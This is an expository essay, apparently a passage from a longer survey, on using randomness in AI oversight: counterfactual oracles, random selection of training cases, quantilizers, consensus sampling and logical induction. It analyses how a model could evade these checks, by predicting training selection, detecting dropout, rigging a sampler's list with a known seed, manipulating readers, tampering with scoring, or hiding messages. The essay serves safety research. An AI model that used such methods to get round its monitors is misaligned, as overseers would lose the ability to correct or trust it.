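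The word "counterfactual" refers to the human, who is usually absent. In an earlier essay, *Human in the counterfactual loop*, Christiano proposed involving a person in each decision with only a small probability, because human time is expensive and people respond slowly. His grant summary for the Future of Life Institute, *Counterfactual Human Oversight*, describes the aim as a system whose behaviour depends on what an operator would have done if she had been involved.

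Christiano thinks the strict version is more than most applications need, and he would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic generator to choose the cases. He studies the strict version to check that an almost perfectly robust method with little overhead exists for extreme situations. His view is plausible for a system that only maps inputs to outputs and has no access to the selection program, but less convincing for an agent that can read files and run code. Either way, a cryptographic generator costs almost nothing compared with a human label, so there is little reason to do without one.

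The guarantee concerns average behaviour. If the developer selects each case with probability 1 percent, she passes over an average of 99 bad answers before selecting the first one, however good the random numbers are. That may be acceptable for a system that recommends articles, but it is not acceptable where one bad answer can do irreversible harm.

### An oracle rewarded only when nobody reads its answer

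In this literature, an oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, though it can still affect the world through people who read its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume as a worst case that at least one possible answer would lead its readers to release the oracle, and that release would bring it the maximum reward. Their counterfactual oracle is designed to remove that reward.

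The oracle gives an answer o to a question about some quantity F, such as a company's share price in three months. With a small probability, an event E called erasure then occurs. After an erasure nobody ever reads the answer, and an automated system waits for the true value of F and scores the answer against it. If no erasure occurs, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero and read the answer afterwards. The reward is therefore

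R = I_E · S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 if E occurs and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is highest when o is the expected value of F. With the common rule S = −(F − o)², the expected reward is

E[R] = −P(E) · (Var(F | E) + (E[F | E] − o)²).

Nobody reads the answer after an erasure, so in that case it cannot change the mean or the variance of F. The answer can change only the last term, which is smallest when o = E[F | E], so the oracle's best answer is the expected value of F if nobody sees the answer. If people did read the scored answers, the oracle might also earn reward by changing F, for example by forecasting a share price collapse that then happens because investors believe the forecast.

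The design limits which questions are useful to ask. If nobody would test a medical treatment after an erasure, the oracle has no incentive to answer accurately about whether the treatment works. The draw must also be independent of the subject of the question. If erasures happened mostly on quiet trading days, E[F | E] would be a forecast for quiet trading days.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. When the prediction was erased, company number i made a profit of 26 − i. When the public saw the prediction, the profit was 70 percent of that figure plus 60 percent of the prediction. A company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if the oracle predicted 6. The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erased episodes.

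They plotted the squared error on erased episodes and on published predictions against the number of erased episodes. The error on erased episodes fell to zero. The error on published predictions did not, because the oracle was predicting what profits would be if its predictions were not published. If the companies come up equally often, that error should settle at about 19, since each published prediction is too low by 30 percent of the undisturbed profit. A predictor trained on published predictions would instead learn the value that comes true when published. For the company in the example, that value solves o = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o, which gives 10.5.

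The experiment shows that the training rule leads to the intended answer. It does not test whether selection stays unpredictable, because the network's only input was the company's identity, so it could not predict an erasure.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) gives a version without a reward function. The oracle predicts the next observation in a sequence as if a special erasure message had just arrived. This works if nothing about the prediction leaks out after an erasure, so that the prediction doesn't affect the probability of the next observation. Comparing the forecasts with and without the message gives an estimate of how much publishing the prediction would change the outcome.

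Wei Dai, a writer on AI alignment, pointed out that counterfactual oversight and the counterfactual oracle are much the same. In Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), an erasure is the selection of an episode for training. The other parts of the design are supervised training, labels that the oracle's output cannot influence, and continuous learning.

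### When the system can predict the selection

Suppose an oracle, given everything it knows, assigns probability q to an erasure. Its expected reward is q times the expected score after an erasure, so the best answer is the same for every q above zero. If q is zero, every answer has an expected reward of zero, so an oracle that knows people will read its answer has no incentive either to be truthful or to manipulate them.

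In this model, if selection is predictable, the oracle becomes useless before it becomes dangerous. But if q is one in a billion, the expected penalty for a wrong answer is ten million times smaller than if q is 1 percent, so any other motive, however slight, could determine what the oracle says.

Trained systems raise a different problem, because training corrects them only on selected cases. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* points out that an oracle might learn to predict how the world will actually develop, or how it would develop without the prediction. The company example shows how training can distinguish the two if the selection is unpredictable. If the oracle predicts the actual world and knows only that erasures have probability 1 percent, it answers about 10.4 for the company that would make 6 without the prediction. When an erasure occurs, the profit is 6 and training corrects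 the error. If the oracle can foresee erasures, it answers 6 when one is coming and 10.5 otherwise. Both answers are accurate, so training never changes the oracle, and every answer that people read is self-confirming.

How much bad behaviour can predictable selection hide? Let T be 1 if a case becomes training data and 0 otherwise, with probability p of being 1. Let B measure how bad the answer is, from 0 to 1, and let b₁ and b₀ be its averages on selected and unselected cases. Then E[BT] = p·b₁, and E[B] = p·b₁ + (1 − p)·b₀, so

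Cov(B, T) = E[BT] − p·E[B] = p(1 − p)(b₁ − b₀),

and therefore

b₀ − b₁ = −Cov(B, T) / (p(1 − p)).

If the answer is independent of the draw, the covariance is zero and so is the gap. At p = 1 percent, p(1 − p) is 0.0099, so any predictive edge, measured as a covariance, produces a gap about 101 times as large.

Suppose a system answers 100 of 10,000 cases badly, and the developer selects 100 cases. If the system cannot predict her choice, she will select one bad answer on average. If it can avoid that overlap, the covariance between selection and bad answers is only −0.0001, but the system answers 1.01 percent of the unselected cases badly and none of the selected ones. The developer then cannot tell from the selected cases whether the system ever answers badly.

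Imperfect prediction also slows correction. If the cases that the system treats as safe have a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection instead of 1 in 100, training examples that could correct its behaviour in those cases are a hundred times rarer.

Perfectly random bits do not help if the selection rule makes some selections predictable. Suppose the developer picks exactly one case at random from each block of 100, and the system can tell when she has picked it, perhaps because it sees the request for a label. The system then knows that no later case in the block will be selected. If it behaves badly on all of those later cases, it does so on half of the unselected cases, on average, without ever being selected for one. The developer can avoid this by giving each case an independent 1 percent chance of selection. The number of selected cases then varies, typically by about ten either way from the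 expected 100 in 10,000, but the system can't use past selections to predict future ones.

### A seed fixed in advance or a fresh draw

Machine-learning engineers often set a seed at the start of a training run and save it with the settings so they can repeat the run exactly. If the same seed also controls which answers are selected for training, it determines the whole list before the system has answered anything. The seed then has to stay secret for the entire run, which may last months.

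If the seed stays secret and the other conditions of the replacement argument hold, the covariance is at most the generator's error e. At p = 1 percent, the gap is then at most about 101e, which is less than one in ten billion for e = 2^−40. If the developer selects only one case in a million, the bound rises to about a million times e, or about one in a million for the same generator, so rare checks need a smaller e to keep the same bound.

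Drawing after the AI has committed to its answer avoids these conditions, and if each case uses fresh physical random bits, the covariance is zero. The developer can still repeat the run by recording each draw after making it and replaying the record.

The system must not be able to influence the draw through the timing of its answer. If the program seeds each draw with the clock time at which the answer arrives, a system that controls how long it takes to respond may be able to control whether that answer is selected.

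The scoring rule can give an oracle a preference about that result. Under −(F − o)², an erasure can only lower its reward, so it would rather avoid one. Armstrong and O'Rourke also use a family of rules that includes F² − (F − o)². This rule has the same best answer, but the expected score for that answer is never negative, so the oracle would rather cause an erasure.

Making the random draw late is harder when the system acts in the world. After an agent has sent an email, a developer can still decide whether to label that action for training, but she can no longer ensure that nobody will ever read the email. Counterfactual oversight can therefore cover actions, while erasure works only for outputs that she can hold back until after the draw.

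### Failures that perfect randomness does not prevent

A commenter on Dai's post warned that if several groups run counterfactual oracles on the same question without coordinating their random draws, each oracle will learn from episodes in which the others' answers are still public.

The company experiment can be extended to show how large this effect is. Suppose two firms each run an oracle with its own 1 percent chance of erasure, and investors follow whichever prediction is public when the other is erased. In 99 percent of one oracle's training episodes, the other oracle's prediction has affected the profit. If both oracles learn the average profit in their own erased episodes, then for the company that would make 6 they settle where

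o = 0.01 × 6 + 0.99 × (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × o),

which gives about 10.4. This is almost the fully self-confirming value of 10.5, although each firm has followed the design correctly. Better random numbers would change nothing. A single draw that erases both answers together would bring the predictions back to 6. The firms could share a secret seed, at the cost of one more place from which it could leak, or rely on a public source that publishes fresh random values after both oracles have answered.

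Asking again after an erasure causes the same problem. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that if the operators respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle the same question, the first may anticipate this. Its best answer is then E[F | E₁], which includes the effect of the second oracle's published answer. The operators wanted E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected value when nobody reads either answer. To avoid this, they have to leave the question unanswered after an erasure, even if it is urgent.

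Training may also produce a system that does not pursue the reward its designers intended, a difficulty Dai lists as the problem of inner alignment. Suppose an oracle gains G whenever people read a manipulative answer and loses L whenever one is selected for scoring. With p = 1 percent, the oracle gains on average from manipulation if G is more than L/99. An oracle with a large enough stake in the outside world does not need to predict the draw, because it can manipulate every time and accept the occasional loss. Training would discourage this behaviour if the score revealed it, but the oracle might successfully manipulate people at least once before that happened.

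A physical machine has to compute even a simple score, and a capable system might tamper with that machine. Dai first wrote that a secure program comparing the output with an independent label would rule this out, but changed his mind after an objection from the researcher Alex Turner. One system might try to give an answer close to the label, while another might try to make the machine record a small error. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so they cannot be distinguished by randomly selecting more such episodes.

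The training algorithm matters too. One commenter imagined an algorithm that replaces all of a network's parameters with random ones after a failure and leaves them unchanged after a success. Over many episodes, it would tend to keep networks that arrange for their own future successes, even though it judges each episode separately. The commenter later withdrew the suggestion that this carries over to common learning algorithms. Gradient descent, the usual method, adjusts the parameters to reduce the error in the current episode, so it does not directly favour networks that sacrifice the current episode for later ones. Another participant still found it plausible that training would produce systems with longer-term aims, because such systems may be simpler or easier for training to find.

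Dai also lists problems that depend on who controls the labels. The oracle may predict that a hostile government or another AI will take over its training data, and so start giving answers that suit that future controller. Or it may conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators will change the training signal. Random selection does not protect against either problem, and may even concentrate the risk, since whoever controls the labels on the selected 1 percent of cases shapes the system's answers to all of them.

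Dai also worries that an oracle that cannot predict people exactly may approximate them with something that has a human-like mind but different values. Dai's other concern is that when the world changes, the oracle may perform badly, or even harmfully, until continued training lets it adapt.

### Cues other than the draw

A system may also recognise training from something other than the random selection. In counterfactual oversight, the system answers before the selection, but the training algorithm may run it again on each selected case to compute the update. If this second run differs in any way from an ordinary run, the system could in principle behave differently during it, and training would then correct behaviour that the system never shows in deployment.

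One possible difference is dropout, a training technique that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero. Developers switch it off in deployment. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters could notice it. They showed each model two sentences, applied dropout or random noise to its internal values during one of them, and asked which one. When the perturbation was strong enough, every model was right at least around 80 percent of the time, and most were always right.

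They then showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it was perturbed. No model answered yes more than 12.6 percent of the time when the sentence was unperturbed. At the strongest settings where the models could still answer simple questions, most models reported dropout at least 66 percent of the time and noise at least 95.9 percent. To check whether the perturbations just made the models more likely to say yes, the researchers asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, such as whether an English sentence was in French. The models rarely answered yes to these questions.

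Telling dropout from noise was harder. Only two Qwen models became more accurate at identifying both kinds of perturbation as the perturbations grew stronger. With the labels "masking" and "jitter", one of them correctly identified noise up to 86.7 percent of the time. Most of the other models improved when the prompt included labelled examples. According to their technical documentation, none of the eight models was trained with either perturbation.

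These models detected that a random process was at work without predicting any of its numbers. They could have done this whether the numbers came from dice or from a cryptographic generator. The remedy is to use dropout in both the training run and the ordinary run, or in neither.

The experiments do not show that any model uses this cue to behave differently. The experiments perturbed only the target sentences, so the model could compare them with the normal text in the rest of the prompt, whereas dropout in training usually affects everything. Fornasiere and colleagues also note that many recent language models are trained without dropout, although some developers still use it at large scale. However, they see an incentive for a model trained with dropout to use it as a cue. If training rewards a different answer from the one the model considers best, the model can avoid an unwanted update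 by giving the rewarded answer in training and its preferred answer in deployment.

A model may recognize training more easily from the content of a task than from dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues quote a June 2026 report in which Anthropic writes that its recent models "can distinguish the training and deployment distributions". Choosing training cases at random from real deployment cases removes this cue, because every training case is then also a deployment case. It does not help a developer who trains mostly on artificial tasks and supplements them with a random sample of real cases.

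### Keeping deployed answers out of training

Yoshua Bengio's research organisation LawZero proposes to avoid the selection problem by not training on the results of deployed answers. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a system that learns from a fixed dataset to estimate the probability that statements are true. Its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from a prior and the data. They call the predictor disinterested because training does not favour answers for the effects they have.

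During a training run, nothing may reward or select a predictor because of the consequences of deploying it. Developers therefore may not choose between saved versions based on how they performed in use. They may add observed consequences to the dataset for a later run, but only as ordinary facts for the predictor to explain. The predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers, and a separate safety check can withhold an answer if those effects look harmful.

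The system therefore has no random selection of deployed answers to predict. But this design lacks the continuous correction that Christiano wanted. If the world changes or the predictor makes systematic mistakes in use, the predictor cannot be corrected until the next run.

The safety argument still uses randomness in two other places. One is the training process, which Bengio and colleagues treat as random because of its initial parameters, data sampling and update noise. They prove that the probability of a dangerous predictor at any stage of training is at most C × R. Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The proof is short if C is assumed to be finite, but the bound is useful only if C × R is small. The argument that it is small relies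 on the idea that serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that nothing in training favours such errors.

In practice, a pseudorandom generator produces the initial parameters and the order of the data. The bound does not automatically carry over to this case, because the replacement argument requires a feasible way to recognise the failure. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous predictor by its expected harm under the exact posterior, which they acknowledge is generally infeasible to compute. The bound does follow if the assumptions about C and R are made directly for generated parameters, but it is harder to tell whether those assumptions are true, since neither number can be computed in practice.

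To give a sense of scale, Bengio and colleagues consider a harm that requires 10,000 wrong safety judgements, each with probability 1 percent. If the errors were independent, the probability of all of them would be 10^−20,000. The theorem does not assume independence, and without it the probability could be far higher. A neural network uses the same parameters for every judgement, so one misunderstanding could cause thousands of errors together.

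Randomness also enters through the model of the world, because Bengio and colleagues assume that events depend partly on independent, uniformly random noise. They use this assumption to define a predictor without preferences about the future, whose answers must stay consistent under any relabelling of future events that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. The training process must respect the same symmetry. If the past already determines an event, no such relabelling can change it, so the condition does not apply to it.

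In one of their examples, a number moves around a circle of K positions, and published predictions influence its steps. Just after deployment, a random offset shifts its starting point, with every offset equally likely. Relabelling the random bits can turn one offset into another, so a predictor that satisfies the condition cannot steer the number towards any particular position. If a generator instead computes the offset from a seed that counts as part of the past, the offset is already determined, and this symmetry no longer rules out steering. A predictor with bounded computation and no access to the seed might still be unable to exploit the offset, but that protection would depend on the strength of the generator.

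## Sampling an action from a trusted distribution instead of choosing the best

Choosing a system's actions at random can limit harm more directly than choosing its training cases at random. The usual model of a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is risky if the utility function leaves out something people care about. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that tries to win money on the stock market with no regard for whether it causes a crash. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed an alternative that she called a quantilizer.

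### The quantilizer and its cost bound

A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, which gives each action a probability, such as how likely a person would be to take it. It ranks the actions by estimated value and keeps the best ones, up to a fraction q of the total probability. It then samples from these in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 1 it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it comes to choose only the highest-ranked actions that the base distribution allows.

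Suppose the base distribution makes 100,000 actions equally likely. One causes a disaster with a harm of 1, and the others cause no harm, so the expected harm of the base distribution is 0.00001. The value estimates don't include the disaster, and that action has the highest estimate. A maximizer takes it every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the top 1,000 actions, so it takes the disastrous one with probability 0.001.

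The same limit holds in general. Let D(a) be the base probability of action a and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. The quantilizer drops some actions entirely and raises the probability of the rest to at most D(a)/q. If c(a) is the cost of an action and is never negative, then

E_Q[c] = Σ Q(a)·c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ D(a)·c(a) = E_D[c]/q.

With q = 0.01 and a base cost of 0.00001, the expected cost is at most 0.001, and the example reaches this limit. The bound holds even if nobody knows the cost function. Taylor shows that quantilization achieves the highest estimated value of any strategy with this guarantee.

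Always taking the action at the 99th percentile would cause a disaster every time if the disastrous action happened to be at that position. The Bayesian argument against randomizing doesn't apply, because the bound has to hold for every possible cost function, including one that puts the whole cost on a single action.

The proof never uses the estimated values, so the bound holds for any ranking of the actions. Even if an untrusted AI supplied the ranking and deliberately put the disastrous action first, the probability of choosing it would be at most 0.001.

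Nobody can rank every possible plan, so a practical substitute is to draw N actions from the base distribution D and take the best. An action can be chosen only if it is among the N drawn, so its probability of being chosen is at most N·D(a), and the expected cost is at most N times the base cost. Taking the best of 100 therefore has the same bound as q = 0.01.

### The bound with a pseudorandom generator

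Suppose the sampler gets its random bits from a generator with error e, and the cost is efficiently computable and lies between 0 and M. If the other conditions of the replacement argument hold, the bound becomes

E[c] ≤ E_D[c]/q + e·M.

With M = 10^9 and e = 2^−40, the extra term is about 0.0009, so the bound in the example rises from 0.001 to about 0.0019.

This is a large relative increase for such a small e. If a disaster of cost 10^9 accounts for the whole base cost of 0.00001, its base probability is 10^−14, and the quantilizer raises this to at most 10^−12. The generator can add up to 9.1 × 10^−13, which nearly doubles that maximum. To keep the bound almost unchanged, e has to be small compared with the probability of the disaster, and people accept only tiny probabilities of very large harms. With M = 10^15, the same generator adds up to 909, which makes the bound useless. Each thousandfold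 increase in M requires dividing e by about 2^10. A sound cryptographic generator needs only a longer seed to do this, and e = 2^−80 brings the extra term for M = 10^15 below one billionth.

Limiting the relative error would be more natural for rare events. *Pseudorandomness when the odds are against you* (Artemenko, Impagliazzo and colleagues) studies generators that change a probability by at most a small percentage plus a very small constant. With a relative error of 1 percent, a probability of 10^−12 would become at most 1.01 × 10^−12, plus that constant. But these generators are meant for derandomization, so they might not resist an AI with more computing power than the sampler.

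### When the AI that prepares the list knows the seed

A simple sampler puts the 1,000 best actions in a list and uses the generator to pick a position. With truly random bits, the order of the list makes no difference, so a designer has little reason to control it. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) follows Taylor in allowing any order among actions with the same estimated value.

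But suppose an AI prepares the list and knows the seed. It can work out that the generator will pick position 417, and put the disastrous action there. That action should have a one in a thousand chance of being picked, but now it is certain to be. The expected cost rises from 0.001 to 1, even though the base distribution, q and the generator are unchanged.

Requiring alphabetical order doesn't help if the AI also estimates the values, because it still decides which actions are on the list. It only has to include 416 actions that come before the disastrous one and 583 that come after it. Drawing N actions and taking the best has a similar weakness if the AI designs the encoding, meaning the rule that turns random bits into actions. The AI can swap the codes of two equally likely actions so that the bits the generator is about to produce stand for the disastrous one. Checking the distribution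 wouldn't reveal the swap, because every action keeps its correct base probability.

The same problem arises in sorting. *On Trivial Predictability*, an essay on the website of the PCG family of random number generators, explains that anyone who can predict the generator behind quicksort's random choices can arrange the data to make the sort very slow. The essay adds that one wrong bit can spoil the arrangement. Similarly, an AI that expects position 418 when the generator picks 417 gains nothing. But partial knowledge still helps on average. If the AI can narrow the position down to ten possibilities, it succeeds one time in ten, a hundred times more often than the bound allows.

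The AI may not need to read the seed to predict the generator's output. *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies* (Antunes, 2025) lists Mersenne Twister, PCG and Philox as the generators used by common machine-learning software. These are general-purpose designs, and programmers have long known how to predict Mersenne Twister's later outputs from its earlier ones.

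An AI that can't predict the draw may still be able to force a new one, for example by crashing the program whenever the sampler picks anything other than the disastrous action. Even with perfectly random bits, it would have a 50% chance of getting that action within 693 draws.

To prevent all this, the operator can have the AI submit the complete list and encoding first, then make a fresh draw and count only the first one. In the problem Taylor set out to solve, the utility function is incomplete, but nobody is arranging the list to exploit the sampler. Even a poor generator is then usually good enough, because nothing connects its errors with the harmful actions.

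### Weaknesses that better random numbers would not fix

The bound multiplies the base distribution's expected harm by 1/q, so it is useful only if the base distribution is already very safe. If one base action in 50 causes a disaster with a harm of 1 and the rest cause none, the bound for q = 0.01 is 2, which is more than the harm of a certain disaster. The bound is even weaker for ambitious tasks because they require a smaller q. If only one plan in a billion from the base distribution would cure a disease, q has to be around 10^−9 for the quantilizer to find such a plan reliably, and the bound then allows a billion times the base distribution's expected harm.

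Harm can also accumulate. If each use has an expected harm of up to 0.001, a thousand uses may have an expected harm of 1. If a disaster requires a particular sequence of actions, the increases in the probability of each action multiply. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 can double the probability of an action at each step, so it can make a particular sequence of 20 actions about a million times more likely than under the base distribution. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to Markov decision processes, in which each action affects the next situation, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for computing the policy. It models the unknown harm as a penalty in the reward, so it relies on the total harm being a sum of separate penalties.

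Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. One task rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a system trained to maximize that reward leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers on the true objective in all three tasks. With q = 0.01, the quantilizer also clearly beat plain imitation of the human demonstrations on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. These systems only approximated the ideal quantilizer, because they learned from a limited number of recorded demonstrations. A reply in a discussion on the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

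### Consensus sampling

A quantilizer needs one distribution that people trust. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) instead starts from k models, at least s of which are safe, without knowing which ones. It addresses harms that nobody can find by inspecting an answer, such as a well-hidden security flaw in code or a secret message in an image. The method only needs to sample from each model and compute the probability each model gives to any answer.

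1. Pick one of the k models uniformly at random and draw a candidate answer from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to this candidate.
3. Accept the candidate with probability equal to the average of the s smallest of these numbers divided by the average of all k.
4. If the candidate fails, start again. After R failed rounds, abstain.

With three models, two of them safe, the sampler always accepts a candidate if all three give it the same probability. If the unsafe model gives a harmful answer a probability of 0.3 and the safe models each give it 10^−12, the sampler draws that answer in about 10 percent of rounds and accepts it with a probability of about 10^−11. The probability that a round outputs the harmful answer is therefore 10^−12.

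The average over all k models always cancels in this way. A round outputs an answer with a probability equal to the average of its s smallest probabilities, which is never more than the average over the s safe models. Adding up over all harmful answers and R rounds gives the bound:

risk ≤ R × (average risk of the s safest models).

If the safe models have a risk of 10^−12 and R is 10, the risk is at most 10^−11, whatever the unsafe model does.

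How often the sampler abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. For two models, the overlap is the sum, over all answers, of the smaller of their two probabilities. In the example, if the overlap is at least 0.2, the sampler abstains with probability at most 0.9^R, which is about 35 percent for R = 10 and 1 percent for R = 44. The limit on abstention requires most of the models to be safe, but the risk bound does not.

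Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on 30 image prompts with three sources. Two were ordinary runs of an image model, and the third hid a 20-digit number in each picture. Picking a source at random would produce a picture with a hidden number a third of the time. Consensus sampling never produced one, and its abstention rate fell from 37 percent at R = 1 to zero at R = 4. The test was easy because the source with the hidden numbers stood out by giving its own pictures a probability of 1. With only 30 trials, the results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 12 percent.

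The main practical obstacle is that even harmless language models may hardly overlap on long answers, so the sampler would almost always abstain. Repeated use also weakens the protection. With R = 10, an unsafe model can hide about 3.5 bits of a secret message in each answer, or about 3,500 bits in a thousand answers. The bound also doesn't help much with common failures. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, a talk on the same work, Adam Kalai gives the example of models that users can trick into harmful answers perhaps 5 percent of the time. A tenfold increase in that rate would leave little protection.

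Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, avoid abstention by looking for agreement at each token, or word fragment. They fine-tune a separate model on each supplier's data, generate new training answers from the predictions these models share, and train a fresh model on those answers. In one experiment, this reduced unsafe medical advice while the model remained accurate at classifying users' requests. But the risk bound no longer holds. Their simplest rule takes the lowest probability any model gives each token, then rescales these probabilities to add up to 1. If they add up to 0.99 before rescaling at every token, the rescaling can make a 500-token answer about 150 times more likely.

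### Which draws have to be unpredictable

The risk bound for consensus sampling holds however much computing power the unsafe models have, but it assumes that they can't adapt their probabilities to the sampler's random choices. The sampler makes these choices when it picks a model, draws a candidate and decides whether to accept it.

An unsafe model gains little by predicting which model the sampler will pick. Even if the sampler picked the unsafe model every time, the risk would rise by a factor of at most k, because the acceptance rule divides by an average that includes the unsafe model's own probability.

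An unsafe model gains somewhat more by predicting the acceptance decision. The sampler accepts a candidate if a random number u between 0 and 1 is below the acceptance probability. An unsafe model that can predict u can give its harmful answers the highest probability that will still pass. In the example with three models, if the safe ones give each harmful answer the same probability and have a total risk of ε, the risk in one round becomes about ε/u, up to a maximum of about 1/3. Averaged over u, this is about ε(1 + ln(1/(3ε))), or 28 times the intended risk when ε is 10^−12.

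If the unsafe model can predict the number that selects the candidate, the bound fails. The sampler checks only the candidate's probability, so the unsafe model can give its harmful answer the same 10^−12 that the safe models do. It then arranges the probabilities of its other answers so that the predicted number selects the harmful one. All three models give that answer the same probability, so the sampler accepts it every time. The harmful answer is now output whenever the sampler picks the unsafe model, which raises its probability in one round from 10^−12 to about 1/3. An unsafe model can achieve the same result if it draws its own answers and reports false probabilities, so the sampler must draw the candidate itself, using the models' reported probabilities.

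If a cryptographic generator with a secret seed makes all these choices and the models have bounded computation, the replacement argument adds at most e to the risk. The argument requires a feasible way to recognise the harm, while consensus sampling is meant for harms that inspection can't find. This requirement can often still be met, because the imaginary distinguisher can contain information that a human reviewer lacks. For example, if it has the key to a message hidden in a picture, it can decode the message. If no feasible procedure could recognise a flaw even with such information, the bound is proved only for truly random bits.

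## Agents that explore at random or face a predictor

Suppose an agent must choose between 60 cents for certain and a dollar that it gets only if the 10^100th binary digit of π is 1. The digit is already determined, and a short program would eventually print it, but nobody can run the program for long enough. If no shortcut exists, the agent should treat the digit as a coin toss and take the 60 cents.

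Standard Bayesian theory does not give this advice, as *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains. The laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a statement as of anything that implies it. If the digit is 1, every true statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies that the digit is 1. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. For such an agent no computable sequence is random, so a theory of realistic agents needs another way to assign odds to facts that take too long to compute.

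### Odds for digits that nobody has computed

Garrabrant and colleagues propose an algorithm that gives every mathematical statement a probability and revises these probabilities each day. They treat each probability as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems, which settle the bets. The algorithm is called a logical inductor if no trader with a polynomial-time strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

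What looks random to this reasoner depends on which statements the traders can pick out. Take a sequence of statements, each of which can be proved or refuted. A weighting gives statement i a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting simply selects infinitely many of the statements. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p over a set of weightings if, for every weighting in the set,

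(Σ w_i·T_i) / (Σ w_i) → p,

where the sums run over the first n statements, n grows, and T_i is 1 if statement i is a theorem and 0 otherwise. The set that matters contains every weighting that an efficient procedure can compute from the inductor's prices, provided it depends on them continuously. This is von Mises's idea of a random sequence, with efficient selection rules that can also see the prices.

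Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if an efficiently computable list of such statements is pseudorandom with frequency p over this set, then the probability that the inductor gives statement n on day n converges to p. Roughly, if the price were more than 5 cents below p on infinitely many days, a trader could buy on only those days. This rule for choosing days is one of the weightings, so a fraction p of the purchases pays out, and the trader earns at least 5 cents a share on average. If the trader caps how many unsettled bets it holds at once, its profits grow without limit, which the definition of a logical inductor rules out. If the price were too high, a trader could profit by selling.

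In the main example, statement n is that a certain decimal digit of π is a 7. The digit's position grows so fast with n that computing the digit soon becomes infeasible. If no efficient rule predicts these digits, the inductor learns to give each statement a probability of about 10 percent. It would do the same if someone rolled a ten-sided die for each statement, because a truly random sequence is pseudorandom in this sense with probability 1.

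The digits of π involve no seed or secret information, so they are unpredictable only until someone finishes the long computation that produces them. The inductor itself eventually moves each price to 0 or 1, and until it does, a predictor with more computing time could profit by trading at its price of 10 percent.

Some unpredictable sequences don't meet the definition. Suppose the statements come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and a single distant digit of π decides whether all the statements in a block are true or false. If the first three blocks are false and the fourth is true, 90 percent of the statements so far are true. If the fifth block is then false, only 9 percent are. The frequency never settles, although 50 percent is the right probability for each statement. A stronger theorem covers this case by considering only weightings that spread their weight thinly over time,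 so that no rule can bet on an entire block before learning whether its statements are true.

All these results hold only in the limit. The theorem puts no bound on how long convergence takes, and an algorithm can have absurd beliefs on any finite number of days and still count as a logical inductor. The definition of pseudorandomness also covers only long-run frequencies, while a cryptographic generator has to pass every efficient test. These results explain why a bounded reasoner should treat distant digits of π as chance, but an auditor could not use them to show that next week's inspection list is safe.

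### Promises, tests and bets on π

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) studies choices rather than beliefs. Its agent faces a series of decisions. In each one, it picks an option, estimates the reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are efficient programs that each recommend an option and predict its reward.

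They call an agent rational if it meets two conditions. It must not overestimate, which means that its estimates may not exceed its actual rewards on average in the limit. It must also cover every hypothesis. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent needs evidence for turning it down. It gets this evidence from tests, which are rounds in which it does what the hypothesis recommends. The sum over the tests of

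reward − promise

must fall towards minus infinity.

An auction among the hypotheses can produce such an agent. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The highest bidder chooses the action, pays its bid and collects the reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much runs out of money. Each hypothesis also receives a small allowance every round, for example 1/(n·i²) for hypothesis i in round n. Its allowances add up to infinity, so it can eventually afford another test, but the average cost of all the allowances per round goes to zero.

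Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to π. In round t, the agent chooses between a bet that pays the 2^t-th binary digit of π and a known payment x_t. Suppose x_t alternates between 0.3 and 0.6.

One hypothesis always recommends taking the known payment and promises exactly that amount, x_t. The payment always matches the promise, so the agent can reject this hypothesis only finitely often, and its estimate must eventually be at least x_t. Another hypothesis always recommends betting on π and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, its tests of this hypothesis pay 0.5 on average, so it can't keep rejecting this one either. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. The agent's estimate must therefore approach at least 0.5 in rounds where the known payment is 0.3, and reach at least 0.6 in the others.

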